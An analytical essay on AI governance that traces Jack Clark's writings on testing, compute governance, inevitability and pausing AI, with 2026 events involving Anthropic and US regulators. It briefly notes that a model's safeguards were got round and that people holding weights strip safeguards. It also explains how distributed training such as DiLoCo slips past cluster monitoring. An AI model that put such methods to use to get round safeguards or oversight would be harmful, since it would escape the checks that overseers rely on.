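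This kind of testing played little part in the clearest case of a government restraining a lab. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company shut both off for everyone to comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the US government, the British institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. As Anthropic understood it, the order was based on a single narrow way around those safeguards, which exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

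Anthropic is an interested party, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. But if the company's account is roughly right, the government did what Clark warned about in 2023 and took a drastic measure based on little measurement. The episode also exposes a gap in his argument. He told the Council that evaluation would let governments hold companies accountable, but he said little about the legal powers they would also need. Long and careful testing did not settle whether the models could stay on sale, because no law specified which results should lead to which action. Anthropic now says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process based on technical facts.

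So far, testing has mostly informed governments. It has probably restrained companies a little, since developers can fix weaknesses that testers find before a release, but whether to fix them is largely up to the developers.

The White House accord of September 2026 might change this. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December they agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord is voluntary, and Faisal (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that it has no penalty for missing the date. Each company will hire its own auditor, as Enron hired Arthur Andersen, which approved its misleading accounts. The accord also does less for state capacity than Clark wanted,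 because private firms will have the expertise. And the companies must hire the auditors before they have agreed what the auditors should check against. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the deadline for minimum standards on internal controls is in January.

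## Doubts about whether AI can be controlled

Tests and audits are useful only if somebody can still change course after seeing the results. In 2023 Clark was less sure that anyone could than he had sounded at the Security Council. *Import AI 337*, published on 21 August, a month after the speech, listed six questions about AI that confused him. The technology and the policy debate were both moving fast, and people could look at the same facts and disagree completely about what to do. Zvi Mowshowitz replied to all six questions a few days later in *AI #26*.

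### What confused Clark

Clark did not say whether AI should be built by a few large developers or many small ones. He wrote that people who worry most about safety tend to want fewer developers, while people who worry about concentrated power want more. Zvi would centralise frontier models and leave ordinary applications to everyone. That is sensible, but it requires knowing beforehand which models are dangerous, and a capability overhang makes that hard. Clark's two camps also leave out people who would rather wait. That December, he reported on nine Twitter polls run by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In each poll, a majority preferred delaying advanced AI by a decade to letting one group monopolise it, though Buterin's followers probably dislike central control more than most people do.

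Clark then asked whether safety had become an argument that the end justifies the means. He wrote that the surer people are that powerful AI is close and probably fatal, the more comfortable they become with authoritarian controls, or even with bombing data centres. He thought safety was "a real issue" and called many of the methods for aligning and inspecting models "juvenile" compared with the models' abilities. But he still hoped there were ways to make AI safer "without making profound sacrifices on access or inclusivity". Zvi replied, "I really, really do not think that there are", and pointed out that nobody makes medicines safe without limiting access to them.

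The comparison with medicines supports licences and compulsory tests, which many industries already face, but it doesn't support bombing. Clark's question is weaker because it combines the two. Someone can think extinction likely and still oppose an air strike, because it might start a war and the research would continue elsewhere.

He also asked whether existing methods were good enough to produce extremely powerful systems, or whether a new design, say five times as efficient as the transformer (the type of neural network behind GPT-4), would disrupt everyone's plans. Zvi found both answers plausible, but thought a fivefold gain would not matter much, because it equalled less than two years of normal improvement in algorithms and would bring powerful AI forward by only a year or so. Progress since then favours the first answer, since the labs have largely extended existing methods to get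 from systems that pass the bar exam to systems that tackle open conjectures. This makes AI harder to control, because there may be no missing discovery for governments to guard.

Clark's wording suggests he doubts that anyone can slow or choreograph progress. The history of science is full of "crazy rebels", he wrote, and the wish for orderly progress might be more of a "political aesthetic desire" than a logical one. Zvi answered that lone inventors matter less and less in AI, which now takes large teams, accumulated skills and expensive computing. Zvi's argument is stronger. The Wright brothers could build an aeroplane with the earnings of a bicycle shop, but nobody can train a frontier model on that budget, and governments can regulate a few large companies much more easily than scattered rebels.

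Clark's last question was how much permission developers need before they change society irrevocably. Social networks and Uber had grown enormous with little regard for the societies they changed, and he leaned towards asking more of AI, concluding that "we are going to need to do some things differently". Zvi said society had to set the rules, while developers had to judge for themselves whether a change was good. He would let most AI products go ahead and regulate those that might kill everyone. The distinction is a good one, because people who dislike Uber can avoid using it, but nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction. Neither man explains who would give consent, given that the risk extends to everyone and a parliament can speak only for its own citizens.

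Clark ended by candidly admitting that his own influence made him uneasy, though his company continued to train models. He wrote that frightening things often start with a small group deciding how the world should work, but that keeping quiet would make him a bystander. He settled for sharing his confusion publicly and invited readers to coffee.

### Cheap copies and scattered computers

Many proposals for controlling AI rely on *compute governance*, which means monitoring or restricting the large computer clusters that developers use for training. Clark asked what would happen if building frontier models required such clusters much less than people thought. Developers could already shrink a model by storing its numbers less precisely, adapt it with little computing power by training a small add-on, and spread training over mismatched machines far apart. Zvi shared the worry. He guessed that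 efforts without large clusters would stay far enough behind for now, but that this would delay the problem only for a limited time.

Clark had described a case of cheap copying in March. Researchers at Stanford paid about $500 to have OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model with about 175 billion parameters, write examples of how to follow instructions. They then spent about $100 training a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on those examples. In blind comparisons, the resulting model, Alpaca, won 90 times and the OpenAI model won 89. Alpaca also passed Clark's own test, the question of how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting.

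With only 179 comparisons, chance could easily have moved the score by a dozen wins either way even if the two models were equally good, so Alpaca may have been noticeably worse. The $600 also leaves out what Facebook spent on LLaMA and what OpenAI spent on the model that wrote the examples. Alpaca is therefore good evidence that others can copy a leading model cheaply, but almost no evidence that anyone can build one cheaply. OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to train competitors, but Clark noted that criminals don't care about such terms.

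DeepMind's DiLoCo, which Clark covered in November, is a more direct threat to compute governance. In ordinary training, the chips share their results after every step, so they need very fast connections and usually sit in one building. With DiLoCo, each of k clusters starts from the same weights, θ, and trains alone for several hundred steps, ending with its own weights θᵢ. The clusters then combine their changes:

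new θ = θ − η × (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ)

The sum adds up how far each cluster has moved, and η sets how much of the average movement to apply. The real method also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which takes almost two minutes to send on a 10-gigabit connection. Sending that after every step would leave the chips idle most of the time, but sending it every 500 steps adds little delay.

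DeepMind's researchers reported slightly better results than ordinary training, with 500 times less communication. But their largest model had 400 million parameters, while commercial models had tens or hundreds of billions. Clark wanted to know whether the method would work above a billion parameters, whether scattered training would reduce quality somewhat at scale, and whether clusters of different sizes could work together.

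Training across distant sites does work above a billion parameters. The start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model this way in late 2024. In April 2025 it began a 32-billion-parameter run with 18 contributors in America, Australia and northern Europe. That was 80 times the size of DiLoCo's largest model and came when Clark had predicted, as he pointed out. The comparison overstates the progress, because the 32-billion run refined an existing model rather than training one from scratch. Clark also predicted a run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025, which was a few months too soon. In March 2026 the Covenant project released a 72-billion-parameter model that its contributors had trained from scratch over the internet.

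Covenant's model was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb estimates six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 5 × 10²³ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about twenty times as many. So Zvi's guess has held up, and regulators who watch the biggest clusters will still find the most capable models. They will miss a growing number of weaker ones, some of which would have been at the frontier a few years ago. Governments can also track chip sales, because a training run needs as many chips when they are spread across many sites.

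Controls on training do little about models that already exist. In December 2023 Clark described LinguaLinked, software that let four phones jointly run models of up to 3 billion parameters. People with a model's weights have also been able to remove its safeguards.

### Is the technology inevitable?

By December 2023 Clark doubted that any individual could do much about AI's direction. In *Import AI 351*, published on 3 December, Clark (2023) wrote that people close to the centre of the field feel they have influence over it, but that this feeling is almost always "a hubristic illusion". He argued that money was pouring in, the technology was useful to a great many people, and there were too many actors for one person to perform a "pivotal act", a single deed that settles how AI turns out. Given enough time and rising resources, he expected nearly everything the technology made possible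 to happen, and he called this "overdetermined".

Individuals can still put resources into a capability so that it arrives sooner, describe clearly what is coming, or do both. They can also refuse to take part, although Clark felt this was like not voting, which is also a political act. He expected the politics of AI to overtake the technology, much as globalisation overtook the shipping container, and said he would have preferred to work on something with less political weight.

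The large number of AI developers gives less support than it seems to for the claim that dangerous AI is inevitable. Suppose 50 developers each have a 5 per cent chance of building some dangerous system in a given year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Clark is right that one developer dropping out makes almost no difference. But a treaty, a law or a shortage of chips would restrain all 50 at once. If it cut each developer's chance to 0.5 per cent, the probability that at least one succeeds would fall to about 22 per cent.

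Through the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments ended nearly all production of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, even though many companies in many countries made them. A pause in AI would be harder, partly because AI developers would have no substitutes to sell, as CFC manufacturers did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls it an "extremely complex process of AI arms control", since several well-funded labs in several countries would have to agree. Clark also noted that controls provoke evasion, and gave the example of Shoggoth Systems, an anonymous project for distributing models outside any central platform.

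His own list also undercuts the claim. If a developer can speed up a capability by spending money on it, the timing is not fixed, and developers who hold back can delay it. A delay of a few years could matter a great deal if people used the time to build defences.

Inevitability is also a convenient belief for someone who builds AI, because it makes the builder less responsible for the result. Clark's list somewhat resembles his own job, since he helps to advance the technology at Anthropic and then writes about it in Import AI. That job has paid well, and Forbes put his fortune at $15.5 billion in September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中AI* (2026).

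A convenient belief can still be true, and Clark did write that no one in the field is a bystander in a moral sense. The bigger problem for him is that if no individual or lab can change where AI is going, then founding a safety-minded lab can't change it either, and Anthropic loses its main justification for building frontier models. But if Anthropic can make a difference, then its decision to stop building those models could make one too.

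### An asteroid due in 2036

The next issue has a better model for thinking about an uncertain disaster. Clark summarised a paper by researchers in Argentina, Austria and Mexico on what governments should do in 2023 if an asteroid more than 500 metres across had a 1 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2036. The UN's disaster office would begin preparing, as would the International Atomic Energy Agency, since deflecting the asteroid might take nuclear weapons. Governments would agree on a plan, explain it to the public and write it into law firmly enough to survive a change of leader. If deflection failed, they would turn to disaster relief. The researchers thought the greatest danger was that politicians would play down the risk and put off spending money.

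Clark drew three measures for artificial general intelligence from this:

- an international working group, linked to national institutions that already have the job of preparing for it;
- teaching people about the science and the risks from an early age;
- demonstrating the possible harms with present-day systems, because it is harder to call the asteroid fake "if you bring a fragment of it into the present".

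The demonstrations are the most useful of these, and the British institute's simulated attacks are partial examples. The scenario is also a good argument for acting on a small probability. If an impact would kill 10 million people, a 1 per cent chance of it amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, which would justify a very expensive space mission.

Astronomers can calculate a 1 per cent chance of an asteroid strike from the asteroid's orbit, and more observations will push the estimate towards zero or 100 per cent. In February 2025 the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 reached about 3 per cent, then fell almost to zero within days. Nothing comparable settles arguments about AI, where more data has often left experts as divided as before. No one knows when dangerous AI might arrive, either. Governments also have much less reason to cheat on a plan to deflect an asteroid,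 because no one has a financial stake in it or hopes to use it against a rival.

The comparison with an asteroid also fails in a more hopeful way, because AI arrives only if people go on building it. The word "overdetermined" therefore fits the asteroid, which will keep coming whatever people decide, better than it fits AI.

### From confusion to a brake pedal

In *Import AI 410*, published in spring 2025, Clark called much AI policy "eschatological", meaning that the people behind it fear the end of the world. He wrote that they often don't notice "how completely crazy they sound" or consider the position of the official they are addressing. In his example, an official already dealing with a war, a trade crisis and several terrorist plots hears from an earnest young person with a PhD that something like a god will arrive in two years.

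Every response has drawbacks. Export controls anger a large industry and strain relations with other countries. A new testing institute takes staff or money from other causes. Voluntary commitments mean negotiating with companies that have more people and better information. Passing a law uses up political capital, and the companies try to shape it in their favour. Officials who succeed will have prevented something most voters never expected, and they can't prove that they prevented it.

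The people who raised the alarm won't be satisfied either. Clark compares AI development to Russian roulette and has his expert tell the official, "You put more chambers in the gun, so you bought us more time". With one bullet and a fresh spin before each shot, going from six chambers to twelve extends the average game from six shots to twelve. That extra time is well worth having, but a player who keeps going will still eventually die.

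Anthropic's chief executive puts more of the blame on the people giving the warnings. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that some of the least sensible voices became prominent in 2023 and 2024, sounded religious, and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Clark's account is more useful because it explains why a calm and accurate warning could also fail. He soon gave such a warning himself, telling economists and officials at the IMF's annual meeting in October 2026 that "the singularity is here", meaning that AI had begun to speed up science so much that people would struggle to keep up. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) contains the speech.

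Clark is much less tentative than he was in 2023. In May 2026 he put the chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He has also moved away from claims of inevitability. In June his Anthropic Institute described how AI was speeding up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that full self-improvement of this kind "is not inevitable", which is hard to reconcile with the December 2023 essay. Scientific American reported that the company also wanted people to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier models. In The Interview's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026), Clark told the BBC that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal.

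The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, went on to say that the company "urges a global pause". That overstates its position, because an option to pause is less than a pause. Anthropic has more or less accepted the pause letter's view that the world may need to stop, but it has not said what would make it stop. It went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so it would now have to answer to shareholders if it stopped.

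Clark still thinks there are too many actors for one of them to change the outcome alone, but he now draws a different conclusion. In September he told NPR that slowing AI is a "collective action problem" (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026). People sometimes solve such problems, usually with rules that bind everyone and a way to catch anyone who breaks them. That month, in *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) summarised advice from the research organisation RAND that the US should develop ways to see who has computing power and to verify agreements. Both become harder as distributed training improves, so a way to slow AI would work better if governments built it soon.

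Clark told the IMF meeting that AI was still under human control but that only a few years remained to build safeguards, according to *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), from the Chinese news agency 财联社. Some people in AI safety find even that too hopeful. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in November, in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026), that some had given up on policy altogether, but argued that this was premature. The same week, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the labs.
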